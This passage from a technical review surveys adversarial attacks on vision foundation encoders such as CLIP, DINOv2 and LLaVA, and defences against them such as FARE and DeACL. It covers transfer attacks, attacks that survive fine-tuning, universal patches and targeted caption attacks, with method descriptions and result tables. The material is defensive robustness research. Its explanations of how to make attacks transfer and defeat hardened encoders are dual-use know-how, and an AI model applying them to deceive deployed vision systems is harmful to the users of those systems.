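A much broader study favours DINOv2 over CLIP, but it measures something else. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compare 36 models on ImageNet classification, with training sets from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They call their image changes black-box attacks and group them into six categories:

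- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- semi-transparent circles over the picture
- semi-transparent grids of polygons
- objects cut out and placed on a black or noisy background
- 19 ordinary corruptions, such as noise, blur and weather effects, at five strengths
- paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the objects

The researchers don't compute any of these changes from an encoder's features or gradients, and they don't limit how large the changes can be. In Pulfer and colleagues' terms, this is a test of robustness, not security.

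The score is the attack success rate among originally correct answers. The artistic pictures have no clean originals, so the researchers estimate their rate from the difference in accuracy between artistic and ordinary pictures of the same 200 classes. When they checked this estimate on 19 other attacks, it was too low by about three percentage points on average. A model's overall score is the mean of its six category averages.

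The giant DINOv2 had the lowest overall rate, at 10.3%, closely followed by the large DINOv2. The biggest SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models had rates close to the giant DINOv2's, but were trained on about 155 times as many images. Most CLIP models did worse than their amount of training data would suggest. Four ViT-L/14 CLIP models had rates between 18.5% and 27.1%.

The researchers compared base-size models directly by covering pictures from ten ImageNet classes with a 7 × 7 grid of coloured hexagons and increasing the grid's opacity. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with opacity out of 255.

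| Encoder | 0 | 64 | 96 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 99.97 | 99.26 | 95.82 | 86.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.34 | 96.31 | 87.36 | 69.12 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 99.72 | 98.24 | 90.04 | 59.49 |

CLIP's accuracy declines sooner than DINOv2's, and the gap grows from 3 to 17 points. The supervised model is more accurate than CLIP at opacities 64 and 96 but less accurate at 128, so their ranking depends on the opacity tested. Rankings under an attack on the features could likewise depend on the attack's budget.

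### Dataset size or curation?

Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that careful selection of training images matters more than their number. Across all 36 models, ten times as many training images went with a success rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and ten times as many weights with one 13.4 points lower. Larger models also tend to learn from larger datasets, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two. When the researchers fitted both together, the formula was

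$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\log_{10}(\text{weights})$$

where ASR is the attack success rate in per cent. In this formula, ten times as many images lower the rate by only 0.46 points. Going from DINOv2's 142 million images to SigLIP's 22 billion would therefore lower it by just one point at equal model size.

The comparison of model sizes is slightly unfair to CLIP. The study counts 428 million weights for a CLIP ViT-L/14 and 306 million for a DINOv2 with an image encoder of the same size, apparently because the CLIP figure includes the text encoder. On the fitted line, this makes CLIP look about two points worse for its size, which is too little to explain most of its difference from DINOv2.

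A small effect of dataset size does not prove that curation caused DINOv2's success, since DINOv2 also differs from CLIP in its loss and head. The four CLIP ViT-L/14 models are a better test, because they all use contrastive training with captions:

| Training data | Images | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, smaller set | 400 million | 27.1% |
| MetaCLIP, full set | 2.5 billion | 24.3% |
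| DFN (filtered for quality) | 2 billion | 24.0% |
| LAION and COYO (EVA02 model) | 2 billion | 18.5% |

Training MetaCLIP, which selects images by metadata, on about six times as many images lowered the rate by 2.8 points. DFN, which filters images for quality, had almost the same overall score as MetaCLIP trained on its full set. DFN did better on changes of colour and brightness but worse under heavy masks. With the most opaque circles, it failed on 87.7% of the pictures, compared with 77.3% for MetaCLIP trained on the full set. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

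These results don't support a general rule that data curation matters more than data volume. EVA02's lead is the best evidence for choosing data from several sources, but EVA02 also modifies the standard vision transformer, so its lead may not come from its data. It is unknown whether any of these results carry over to gradient-based attacks, which Zimmerli and colleagues leave to future work.

### What might cause a difference

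**Text alignment** might make CLIP's features easier to attack, but this is untested. CLIP learns to match images to captions, which rarely mention texture or exact position, so its training might do little to keep those details stable in its features. But SigLIP also learns from text and nearly matches DINOv2 under the image changes above. In the same study, the average attack success rate was 27.9% for contrastive models, mainly CLIP and SigLIP, and 28.4% for self-supervised ones. Text alignment does make targeted attacks more convenient, because an attacker can set the target for CLIP with just a class name but needs a target picture for DINO.

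**Curated data** has been tested only indirectly, as described above, and the DINO models' results under attack don't suggest that it helps. DINOv2, which was trained on a large curated dataset, did no better under attack than DINO on NIGHTS, although its training loss was also different.

**Patch-level training** is also only a proposed explanation. DINOv2's masked-patch loss trains its patch tokens directly, whereas CLIP's loss uses only a vector for the whole image. This could make DINOv2's patch tokens more stable, or it could give an attacker more useful information to destroy. Comparing iBOT with DINO would be a better test than comparing CLIP with DINOv2, because iBOT adds a patch loss to DINO's loss and both have ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 versions. Pulfer and colleagues attacked both, but compared the encoders only by relative efficiency, which doesn't show how much accuracy each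 one kept.

**The effect of the head** has been only partly tested. Zimmerli and colleagues classify with text vectors for CLIP, but with a layer trained on ImageNet labels for DINOv2. This could favour DINOv2 even if attacks moved both models' features equally far. In separate tests on clean ImageNet images, DINOv2 ViT-B with a linear head reached 83.4% accuracy, while CLIP ViT-B/16 with text vectors reached 70.1%. Lower accuracy often goes with smaller margins. NIGHTS removes this difference between heads, but its scores are too close to zero to be informative. CLIP's zero-shot collapse on ImageNetV2 has the same problem. Training a linear probe on each encoder with the same images, then attacking it at a series of small budgets, would separate the effect of the head from that of the encoder.

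## Does an attack made on one model work on another?

An attacker can usually download an encoder that a company is likely to use, but not the company's deployed system, which may use a different encoder or the public one with changed weights. Most of the damage described so far came from attacks computed and tested on the same encoder. The practical risk therefore depends on transfer, meaning how much of the damage remains when an attacker computes an attack on one model and uses it against another.

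The earlier toy example, a feature that is a weighted sum of 150,528 inputs, shows why transfer can be partial. Suppose the surrogate and the target each have such a feature, with weights of the same size but partly different signs. The attacker moves every input by $\epsilon = 8/255$ in the direction given by the surrogate's weight. If a share $p$ of the signs agree, the target's feature moves by

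$$\epsilon\sqrt{n}\,(2p-1) \approx 12.2\,(2p-1)$$

If half of the signs agree, as they would by chance, the feature hardly moves. If 55% agree, it moves by 1.2, which is a tenth of the white-box shift but 67 times the typical shift from random noise. By this reasoning, an attack transfers better the more both encoders rely on the same fine patterns, and an attacker can make up for weak agreement with a larger budget.

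### Between image-only encoders

Pulfer and colleagues computed attacks on each of their 18 encoders and tried them on all the others, which gives 306 pairs. Every encoder had a linear classification head and a segmentation head. They tested both attacks on the features and attacks through the heads, at a distortion of 40 dB.

Attacks rarely transferred between the 18 encoders that Pulfer and colleagues tested, and they found no pattern that explained which pairs were affected. DINO and MSN were the most susceptible, and an attack computed on MSN visibly changed DINO's attention maps in one set of example pictures. Attacks were somewhat more likely to transfer between different sizes of the same model family, but often failed to. The encoders included DINOv2 but not CLIP, so this test can't show whether attacks transfer between the two.

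A smaller test in the same paper gives a different impression. It uses iBOT's ViT-B as the surrogate and a distortion of 32 dB, which typically means a change of 6.4 brightness steps instead of 2.55. The table shows percentage accuracy on Imagenette for attacks on the features. All the encoders are ViT-B, and the clean scores come from another test in the paper.

| Attack | iBOT (surrogate) | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
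|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 85.8 | 71.5 | 90.5 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 75.1 | 49.5 | 85.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 5.1 | 50.5 | 38.3 | 80.0 |
| SIA | 0.5 | 17.9 | 13.5 | 39.2 |

MI-FGSM adds momentum to the search. Each step follows a running sum of past gradients instead of only the latest one, so a direction that helps for just one step has less influence. SIA averages the gradients of several randomly transformed copies of the image:

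$$g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x'} L\big(T_k(x')\big)$$

Here $T_k$ is the $k$-th random transformation, $L$ the attack's loss and $m$ the number of copies. Part of the gradient for a single image depends on exactly how its pixels line up with the surrogate's patches. This part changes from copy to copy and tends to cancel in the average. The remaining direction works against many versions of the image, so it is more likely to work against another encoder too. Hu and colleagues give a similar reason for randomly resizing the image during their attack on CLIP. The resizing made every attack they compared much stronger.

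With the same surrogate and distortion, DINOv2 lost 5 percentage points of accuracy under PGD and 51 under SIA. So transfer was rare in the 18-model study partly because the study used plain PGD with a small budget, and the result is poor evidence that the encoders have different weaknesses. White-box results would not have shown that PGD transfers worse than SIA, because PGD was the strongest of the three attacks on the surrogate itself.

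Whether attacks transfer better when made on the features or through the classification head depends on the search method. With PGD and MI-FGSM, attacks through iBOT's head transferred better to all three targets, but with SIA, attacks on its features transferred better.

DINOv2 lost the smallest share of its accuracy under all three attacks, although its training loss is the closest to iBOT's. MSN and MAE use the same ImageNet training data and 16-pixel patches as iBOT, while DINOv2 uses a larger training set and 14-pixel patches. Either difference might have more effect on whether an attack transfers than the loss does.

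Transfer attacks are still improving. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches for the adversarial change in the internal space of an image-generating model. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled four transformers on 86.5% of images on average, compared with 72.8% for the best earlier attack. Its surrogates are conventional networks, not foundation models, but the gain is a reason to treat any measured transfer rate as a lower bound on what later attacks could achieve.

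### When the victim adapts the encoder

A company that starts from a public encoder can adapt it in two common ways. In full fine-tuning, it continues to train all the encoder's weights on its own task, together with the head. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), it freezes the original weights and trains a small correction. For a $d \times d$ weight matrix $W$, the adapted matrix is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $r$ is small. Pulfer and colleagues used $r = 8$ for two matrices in each layer's attention mechanism. One helps determine where a token gathers information (the query matrix), and the other determines what information it supplies (the value matrix). In a ViT-B, each of these matrices has 589,824 weights and its correction has only 12,288. Over 12 layers this comes to about 295,000 trainable weights, or 0.35% of the encoder.

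LoRA is popular because it needs less memory than full fine-tuning. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) cites a comparison on a language model with 7 billion weights, in which full fine-tuning needed about 60 gigabytes and LoRA about 23.

Pulfer and colleagues adapted three encoders to ImageNet in both ways, then attacked the adapted versions with images made using the original public versions. The table shows percentage accuracy on Imagenette.

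| Attack computed on the public encoder | Not adapted | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, features | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE, features | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN, features | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |
| DINOv2, through the head | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| MAE, through the head | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| MSN, through the head | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |

LoRA gives almost no protection. This may be because its correction to each matrix is unaffected by most changes to the input. The matrix $A$ reduces 768 numbers to 8, so it sends at least 760 independent directions to zero. If an attack changes a token's vector by $v$ along one of those directions, then $BAv = 0$, and the adapted matrix responds to the change exactly as the original would. Most of the sensitivities the attacker found in the public encoder therefore probably remain. This isn't guaranteed, because a correction in 8 directions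 can be large, and corrections in 24 matrices can add up.

*DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026), a study of how to detect manipulated photographs, found that LoRA worked better than full fine-tuning at every encoder size. It attributes this to LoRA preserving the general-purpose features from pre-training. LoRA probably preserves the weaknesses of those features too.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in any direction, and here it prevented most of the damage. Pulfer and colleagues don't report the fine-tuned models' clean accuracy, so the exact loss is unknown. But the fine-tuned DINOv2 still reached 92.4% accuracy under the attack on the features, so the attack lowered its accuracy by at most 7.6 points.

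This is not enough to recommend full fine-tuning as a defence. The attack was plain PGD, which also transfers poorly between separately trained encoders, and Pulfer and colleagues did not repeat the test with SIA. Attacks through the head also did more damage than attacks on the features in all six comparisons with adapted models. The public encoder's head and the adapted models had learned the same task, so an attacker who can guess the task has an advantage.

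### Fine-tuned encoders that stay vulnerable

Other studies found that attacks still work after the encoder is fine-tuned. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of six small encoders on STL10, then used their targeted attack. The victim predicted the attacker's chosen class on 84% of the images for the encoder trained with ReSSL, a method without negative pairs, and on more than 99% for the other five. Zhou and colleagues fully fine-tuned a MoCo v2+ encoder on ten classes from each of four datasets and report that AdvEncoder still worked well. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, the large study of tuned encoders, also found that attacks made on public encoders were nearly as effective as white-box attacks.

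The amount of fine-tuning may explain much of the disagreement. Lei and colleagues argue that their encoders' weights were already close to their final values and barely changed. STL10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, whereas Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million. If this explanation is right, we can infer little about a model's security from the fact that it was "fully fine-tuned", because a user can unfreeze every weight and still end up with nearly the same encoder.

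Whether an attack transfers may also depend on its type. AdvEncoder and the targeted attack both train a generator on many images, so their changes to an image may depend less on the encoder's exact weights. PGD fits its change to one image and one set of weights. To test this fairly, one could fine-tune a single encoder by increasing amounts and try both types of attack at each stage.

Fine-tuning also seems to make an encoder's original training method matter less. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self Supervised Learning in Vision* found that the advantage of self-supervised encoders over a supervised one narrowed considerably after fine-tuning. The paper compared training methods, so it doesn't show whether an attack computed on a public encoder still works on its fine-tuned version.

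### From CLIP to DINOv2

In 2023, Inkawhich and colleagues provided the first evidence that attacks transfer between CLIP and DINOv2. They attacked systems that reject unfamiliar images, using an untargeted attack with 20 steps, momentum, random resizing and a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the usual limit.

The victims in the main test were large versions of DINOv2 and SWAG, each with a linear probe that identifies cat and dog breeds. A victim rejects an image if the probe's confidence falls below a threshold, set to accept 95% of clean photographs. The table shows the percentage of attacked photographs whose breed the victim identified correctly, then the percentage it rejected. "Two CLIPs" means LAION's ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14, attacked together.

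| Surrogate | DINOv2 ViT-L: correct | Rejected | SWAG ViT-L: correct | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIPs | 38.1 | 79.2 | 11.0 | 91.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 3.2 | 92.7 | 14.7 | 75.9 |
| SWAG ViT-B | 70.3 | 45.9 | 10.6 | 83.9 |
| Two CLIPs and DINOv2 ViT-B | 2.5 | 95.5 | 4.9 | 91.6 |

An attacker with access only to CLIP could therefore make DINOv2 reject most of the photographs. Attacks made on a smaller DINOv2 worked much better, reducing accuracy almost as much as a white-box attack might. Meta distilled both DINOv2 models from the same giant model, which may have given them similar weaknesses.

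Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. Those made on DINOv2 worked well on SWAG, but those made on SWAG transferred poorly to DINOv2. A low transfer rate from one model to another therefore doesn't show that attacks in the reverse direction would fail.

Inkawhich and colleagues tested the opposite direction only by adding DINOv2 to the two CLIPs. On the same breeds, the other CLIP models, which classified with text vectors, averaged 7.9% accuracy under attacks made with the two CLIPs and 4.0% under attacks that also used DINOv2. Adding DINOv2 evidently made the attacks stronger, but this doesn't show how well attacks made with DINOv2 alone would work against CLIP.

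Some CLIP models made much better surrogates than others. Attacks computed on LAION's ViT-H/14 left the other CLIP models with an average accuracy of 16.4% on the breeds, compared with 57.6% for attacks computed on OpenAI's ViT-L/14. Inkawhich and colleagues suspect that larger models are better surrogates, but similar training may explain the results better than size. Five of the eight CLIP models tested came from LAION, and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was a worse surrogate than OpenAI's smaller ViT-B/32, which left an average accuracy of 49.9%.

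They also tested how much more perturbation budget an attacker needs after guessing the wrong model. A white-box attack often needed only about half the budget to do as much damage as a transfer attack at 16/255. Attacks transferred least well to a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, because both surrogates were vision transformers. Random noise at 16/255 had very little effect on any of the models.

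Targeted attacks also transferred, at least between CLIP models. Inkawhich and colleagues started from random noise and used the same two CLIPs to make it match the name of a chosen class. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which was not used to make the images, assigned the chosen class to 77.8% of them in the breed task and 94.0% in a task with 20 ImageNet classes. Its detector accepted 69.4% and 82.6% of them, respectively, as belonging to the task, even though a person would see mostly noise.

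### From CLIP to systems built on it

In 2024, Hu and colleagues tested whether a public CLIP encoder is enough to attack complete applications. They computed their token-by-token attack on CLIP's ViT-B/16 or ConvNeXt-L, with a budget of 8/255, and never used the targets' outputs or gradients. The targets, all built on CLIP in some way, were 11 segmentation systems, 6 object detectors and 3 captioning systems, two of which also answered questions. The table shows some of the targets' segmentation scores, out of 100, on Pascal Context, a set of photographs with 59 categories.

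| Target and its encoder | Clean | ViT-B/16 as surrogate | ConvNeXt-L as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, ViT-B | 54.1 | 6.1 | 30.8 |
| SAN, ViT-L | 57.7 | 14.4 | 26.2 |
| ZSSeg-Baseline, ViT-B | 46.9 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| FC-CLIP, ResNet-50 | 51.8 | 8.8 | 6.0 |
| FC-CLIP, ConvNeXt-L | 57.0 | 24.8 | 0.9 |

The lowest score, 0.9, is for a target whose encoder has the same architecture as the surrogate. Hu and colleagues allow for a target that contains the exact encoder the attacker downloaded, so some of these results may be closer to white-box attacks on the encoder than to true transfer. Results for a different architecture are better evidence of transfer, and there the ViT-B/16 attack cut the score of FC-CLIP with a ResNet-50 by 83%.

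Attacking CLIP's features worked better than attacking through SAN, one of the segmentation systems. An attack computed through the whole ViT-B version of SAN reduced that version's score to 7.1 points, but the ViT-L version still scored 36.5. The attack on CLIP's features reduced the scores to 6.1 and 14.4. An attacker with the smaller SAN therefore did no better than one with only the public encoder.

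With the better of the two surrogates, the detectors kept on average 29% of their clean score on categories they had seen in training and 14% on new ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that recognising new categories depends more on what CLIP learned than recognising familiar ones does. Question answering suffered least, keeping on average 67% of its clean accuracy. They attribute this to a language model being able to guess some answers from the wording of the question.

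Attacks on LLaVA can be much weaker when they are computed on a different encoder from the one it uses. LLaVA uses CLIP ViT-L/14, and attacks computed on ViT-B/16 lowered its caption score (CIDEr) from 106.9 to 57.0, a loss of 47%. *VEAttack* displaced the features of LLaVA's own encoder and caused a 94% loss with half the perturbation budget. The two studies used different attacks and image sets, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

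Hu and colleagues also tried surrogates that shared CLIP's architecture but were trained on class labels. Attacks computed on these transferred much less to the CLIP-based systems, so a shared architecture is not enough for strong transfer, and similar training seems to matter a great deal.

### Unseen tasks and universal patterns

AdvEncoder and the targeted attack of 2026 address a different kind of transfer, in which the attacker has the encoder but does not know what task it will be used for, and prepares the attack on unrelated images. Zhou and colleagues attacked 14 kinds of encoder trained on ImageNet, with only CIFAR-10 images to work from. The universal pattern succeeded on 64% to 82% of traffic signs and 45% to 68% of STL10 photographs, depending on how the encoder was trained. The visible patch succeeded on 91% to 99% of the signs and 82% to 92% of the photographs.

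On STL10, one can expect a universal pattern to reach a success rate of at most about 90%. The dataset has ten equally common classes, so even if the pattern makes the classifier give every image the same label, that label is correct for a tenth of them. Where the patch succeeds on about 90% of images, it therefore destroys nearly all the information that the classifier needs.

The attack also works on image retrieval. With a DINO encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the universal pattern lowered the retrieval score on traffic signs from 88.5 to 30.7, and the patch lowered it to 10.2.

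Zhou and colleagues conclude that encoders trained with SupCon are relatively vulnerable, but this depends on the training images. On average, the universal pattern succeeded most often against SupCon among encoders trained on CIFAR-10 (88%) but least often against it among those trained on ImageNet (67%). All of these encoders, including the one called DINO, are small ResNet-18 networks.

Lei and colleagues tested whether their targeted attack transfers to unseen encoders. They trained the generator on one ResNet-18 encoder, then attacked others trained on CIFAR-10 by different methods. When the generator was trained on the SimCLR encoder, the attack produced the chosen class on an average of 81% of images across the other eight encoders. With SwAV, the average was 56%, and rates for individual encoders ranged from 4% to 93%.

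These rates are high for a targeted attack, which has to move the features to a particular place in a space the attacker has never seen. The shared training images and architecture probably help. Lei and colleagues don't give a number for their perturbation budget, so the rates are hard to compare with those of other attacks.

The evidence is mixed for the argument that a targeted attack needs a different change for each image. Replacing the generator with one fixed pattern for all images reduced the average success rate from nearly 100% to 9% on photographs of animals and 35% on CIFAR-10. On STL10, the average was still 76%, and the rate was above 90% for four of the seven encoders. So a single pattern can sometimes cause very different pictures to be classified as the attacker's chosen class.

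One of their tests does use a vision foundation model, CLIP's ViT-B/32. The success rate was 97% to 100% in eight of nine combinations of attacker's and victim's images, and 68% in the other, apparently with CIFAR-10 as the attacker's images and photographs of animals as the victim's. The generator was trained on this same CLIP encoder, so the result shows that the attack works on unseen tasks, but not whether it works on unseen encoders. Neither study includes DINOv2. Lei and colleagues attacked a vision transformer trained with DINO's method, but only on CIFAR-10, and their average success rates were 81% to 92%.

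## Can the representations be made harder to attack?

Several defences make an encoder's features much harder to change, but they protect less when the attacker uses the task's head to craft the attack. Nobody has fully tested most of them against an attacker who knows about the defence. Some researchers retrain the encoder on attacked images. Others keep its weights fixed and change its input, by adding learned tokens or processing the image first.

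### Training an encoder on attacked images

The usual way to harden a classifier is adversarial training. For each training image, the researcher computes an attack on the current network, then updates the weights so that the network labels the attacked image correctly. A foundation encoder has no labels to use as targets, and repeating its pre-training with an attack at every step would take a great deal of compute. DeACL and FARE avoid both problems by starting from a finished encoder and using its own features as the targets.

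Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, introduced DeACL for small image-only encoders. It keeps the original encoder $f$ frozen and trains a second one, $f_R$, which usually starts as a copy. If $x'$ is the attacked version of image $x$ and $d$ is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity), the loss is

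$$L_{\text{DeACL}} = d\big(f_R(x),\, f(x)\big) + \gamma\, d\big(f_R(x'),\, f_R(x)\big)$$

The first term keeps the features of clean images close to the original ones, so they stay useful. The second keeps the features of an attacked image close to those of its clean version. The weight $\gamma$ is 2.

Hardening a model after pre-training takes much less computation than doing both at once. Suppose self-supervised training needs $M$ times as many steps as supervised training, and attacking every image makes each step $N$ times slower. Doing both at once then takes $M \times N$ times as much computation as ordinary supervised training, while doing one after the other takes about $M + N$ times as much. With $M = 10$ and $N = 6$, the second approach takes 16 times as much instead of 60.

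FARE, which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, developed for CLIP, has a single term:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{x'}\,\|f_R(x') - f(x)\|_2^2$$

where $x'$ ranges over all images within the budget. In training, ten steps of PGD stand in for the exact maximum. The clean image is itself within the budget, so a small loss also means that the clean features have hardly moved. If the true maximum is $L$, the clean features are at most $\sqrt{L}$ from the original ones, and an attack can move the new encoder's features by at most $2\sqrt{L}$. The one term therefore covers both of DeACL's goals.

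DeACL compares attacked features with the new encoder's clean features, while FARE compares them with the original encoder's. FARE also uses Euclidean distance, which preserves the length of the features as well as their angle. DeACL preserves only the angle. Length matters for systems like LLaVA, whose language model receives CLIP's features at their full length. With FARE, an engineer can replace the encoder without changing the rest of the system.

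TeCoA, an older method, trains CLIP to move the features of attacked images towards the text vector of their correct ImageNet class. It needs labels, uses only ImageNet's 1,000 class names and doesn't keep the length of the features from changing. LLaVA's caption score on clean COCO images fell from 115.5 to 88.3 with TeCoA and to 102.4 with FARE.

FARE's single term isn't necessarily better for security. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar one-term loss, with cosine distance, and it did worse than their two-term version. FARE's main advantage is compatibility, and it also takes little compute. Schlarmann and colleagues hardened CLIP's ViT-L/14 with two passes through ImageNet, which they estimate took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

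### When the attacker knows the task

DeACL worked well in its original test. Zhang and colleagues trained, hardened and tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 throughout. The hardened encoder's accuracy was 80.2% on clean images, 54.0% after a 20-step PGD attack through the head and 45.3% after AutoAttack.

The result did not hold for a foundation model. Kowalczuk and colleagues used DeACL to harden DINO's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, then trained linear heads on it for several tasks. The table shows scores for the original encoder, then for the hardened one. Scores are out of 100, except for depth, which is measured by error, so lower is better.

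| Test | No attack | EmbedAttack on the features | Attack through the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classification | 94 → 91 | 1 → 73 | 0 → 2 |
| CIFAR-100, classification | 76 → 72 | 0 → 55 | 0 → 3 |
| STL10, classification | 98 → 97 | 0 → 83 | 0 → 23 |
| ADE20K, segmentation | 27 → 24 | 1 → 14 | 1 → 1 |
| Cityscapes, segmentation | 45 → 36 | 6 → 31 | 6 → 3 |
| PascalVOC, segmentation | 56 → 51 | 6 → 30 | 0 → 2 |
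| NYU-Depth, depth error | 0.61 → 0.68 | 1.28 → 0.92 | 1.79 → 1.71 |

On CIFAR-10, hardening the encoder with DeACL raised accuracy under EmbedAttack, a representation-level attack, from 1% to 73%. However, an attacker who knew the classification head could still reduce accuracy to 2%, so testing with EmbedAttack alone would have made DeACL seem far more robust than it was.

Both results can be true under the margin argument. DeACL limits how far an attack can move the features, but an attacker who can use the head's gradient to direct the remaining movement can still succeed. EmbedAttack may also have been a weak test for classification because it displaced the class token, whereas attacks on the patch tokens did more damage to undefended DINOv2.

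Hardening protected segmentation less. EmbedAttack still cut the scores on ADE20K and PascalVOC by about 40%, and SegPGD, which attacks through the segmentation head, reduced them to almost zero. Cityscapes also had the largest drop on clean images after hardening, a fifth of the original score. For depth estimation, hardening reduced the error added by EmbedAttack from 0.67 metres to 0.24, but the error added by the attack through the depth head fell only from 1.18 metres to 1.03.

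STL10 is the exception, with 23% accuracy under the attack through the head, compared with 10% for random guessing. Kowalczuk and colleagues note that its images come from ImageNet, which they used for hardening. They suggest that DeACL protects against strong attacks only when the images used for pre-training, hardening and testing come from the same source, as they did in the original study. STL10 and CIFAR-10 share nine of their ten categories, so the difference in results probably comes from the images rather than the categories.

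The studies also differ in the size of the changes they used, which could matter as much. Kowalczuk and colleagues trained DINO to resist changes of up to 4/255 but attacked it at 8/255, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 8/255 for both training and attack. Part of the failure may come from attacking the encoder with changes twice as large as those it was trained to resist.

The training attacks may also differ. Zhang and colleagues compute the attacked images on the encoder they are hardening, so the attacks change as the encoder does. Kowalczuk and colleagues describe DeACL as using attacked images from the original encoder, which would mean that the new encoder is never trained against attacks computed on it. If they computed EmbedAttack on the hardened encoder, the 73% under that attack suggests that their code did more than they describe.

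Training for longer is unlikely to help. Most of the gain against EmbedAttack came in the first 10 of 100 epochs, along with most of the loss in performance on clean images. Kowalczuk and colleagues propose also training against attacks on each task the encoder is intended for. This might work, but it requires knowing the tasks in advance, and people use foundation models partly because they don't have to.

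### Hardened CLIP inside LLaVA

Hardened encoders look much better in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026), which tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with several encoders, including ordinary CLIP, FARE and Sim-CLIP. Like FARE, Sim-CLIP trains CLIP on attacked images while keeping its features close to the original ones. Malik and colleagues retrained the FARE and Sim-CLIP encoders at LLaVA's resolution of 336 pixels, with an attack budget of 4/255 during training.

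Their attacks go through the whole system, including the language model. The standard attack is 100 steps of APGD against one reference caption. The stronger one runs against several reference captions in turn, then runs again on the most resistant images with higher numerical precision. The table gives CIDEr scores for 500 COCO photographs.

| Encoder in LLaVA | No attack | APGD, 4/255 | APGD, 8/255 | Stronger attack, 8/255 |
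|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.30 | 12.86 | 6.34 | 1.63 |
| FARE | 108.69 | 67.22 | 48.55 | 17.91 |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.80 | 60.68 | 38.06 | 14.96 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.31 | 102.26 | 80.96 | 53.14 |

At 4/255, FARE raised the score under attack from 12.86 to 67.22 and lowered the clean score by 10%. Sim-CLIP did slightly worse than FARE on every measure in the table. On VQAv2, the stronger attack reduced LLaVA's accuracy to 0% with ordinary CLIP, 19.1% with FARE and 21.8% with Sim-CLIP, so neither hardened encoder is always better.

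AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the CLIP encoder in the first row, but other researchers trained it from the start on attacked images, using a web-scale collection of captioned images. Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA to work with it. With this encoder, LLaVA's captioning score on clean images dropped very little, and its score under the stronger attack was about three times as high as with FARE.

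Malik and colleagues conclude that methods like FARE can gain only limited robustness because they have to stay compatible with CLIP's original features. That is plausible, but the encoders also differ greatly in how much adversarial training they had. A fairer test would give FARE the same images and computing time as the encoders it is compared with.

Their attempt to harden LLaVA without hardening its encoder is better evidence that the encoder matters. They kept ordinary CLIP as the encoder and trained the language model and the connecting layer on attacked images. The average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the stronger attack stayed at zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, the same training raised the average caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and accuracy on questions from 25.9% to 30.2%. The later parts of the system apparently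 can't recover information that the encoder has lost.

Hardening can also stop an attacker from choosing the caption, but only when the changes to the image are small. Schlarmann and colleagues tested FARE at 4/255 and claim that it makes such attacks on users of vision-language models impossible. Malik and colleagues ran targeted attacks of 10,000 steps and found that FARE gave partial protection at 4/255, but most attacks succeeded at 8/255.

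### Why hardening looks better in LLaVA

FARE kept 62% of LLaVA's clean score under an attack through the whole system, while DeACL left DINO with 2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The two tests differ in almost everything except the training images and the training budget:

| | DeACL on DINO | FARE in LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| Hardening | ImageNet, 4/255, 100 epochs | ImageNet, 4/255 |
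| Test budget | 8/255 | 4/255 in the main comparison |
| Test images | CIFAR-10 and others | COCO photographs |
| Attack | 20 steps of PGD through a linear head | 100 steps of APGD through a language model |
| Score | Right or wrong | Partial credit for similar captions |

The budget and the strength of the attack explain much of the gap. Under the stronger attack at 8/255, FARE kept 16% of its clean caption score. On STL10, the dataset closest to its training images, DINO with DeACL kept 24% of its clean accuracy at the same budget. The measures aren't equivalent, but these figures aren't evidence that FARE protects much better than DeACL.

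A stronger attack lowers scores much further, even without a larger perturbation budget. When Schlarmann and colleagues used the same kind of multi-stage attack at 4/255, FARE's score fell from 102.4 to 40.9. It kept 40% of its clean score, compared with 62% in the tests by Malik and colleagues. Schlarmann and colleagues used lower-resolution images, so the attack may not explain the whole difference.

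The test images probably matter too, since COCO's ordinary photographs resemble ImageNet much more than CIFAR-10's tiny pictures do. But this similarity is not enough on its own. PascalVOC also consists of ordinary photographs, and DINO with DeACL kept almost none of its performance there when the attack went through the segmentation head.

The LLaVA results come only from attacks through the language model. On ordinary CLIP, however, *VEAttack*'s attack on the encoder alone damaged captions more than a single APGD attack through the whole model did. Attacking FARE's features directly might therefore lower the 67.22 further.

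### Adding secret tokens

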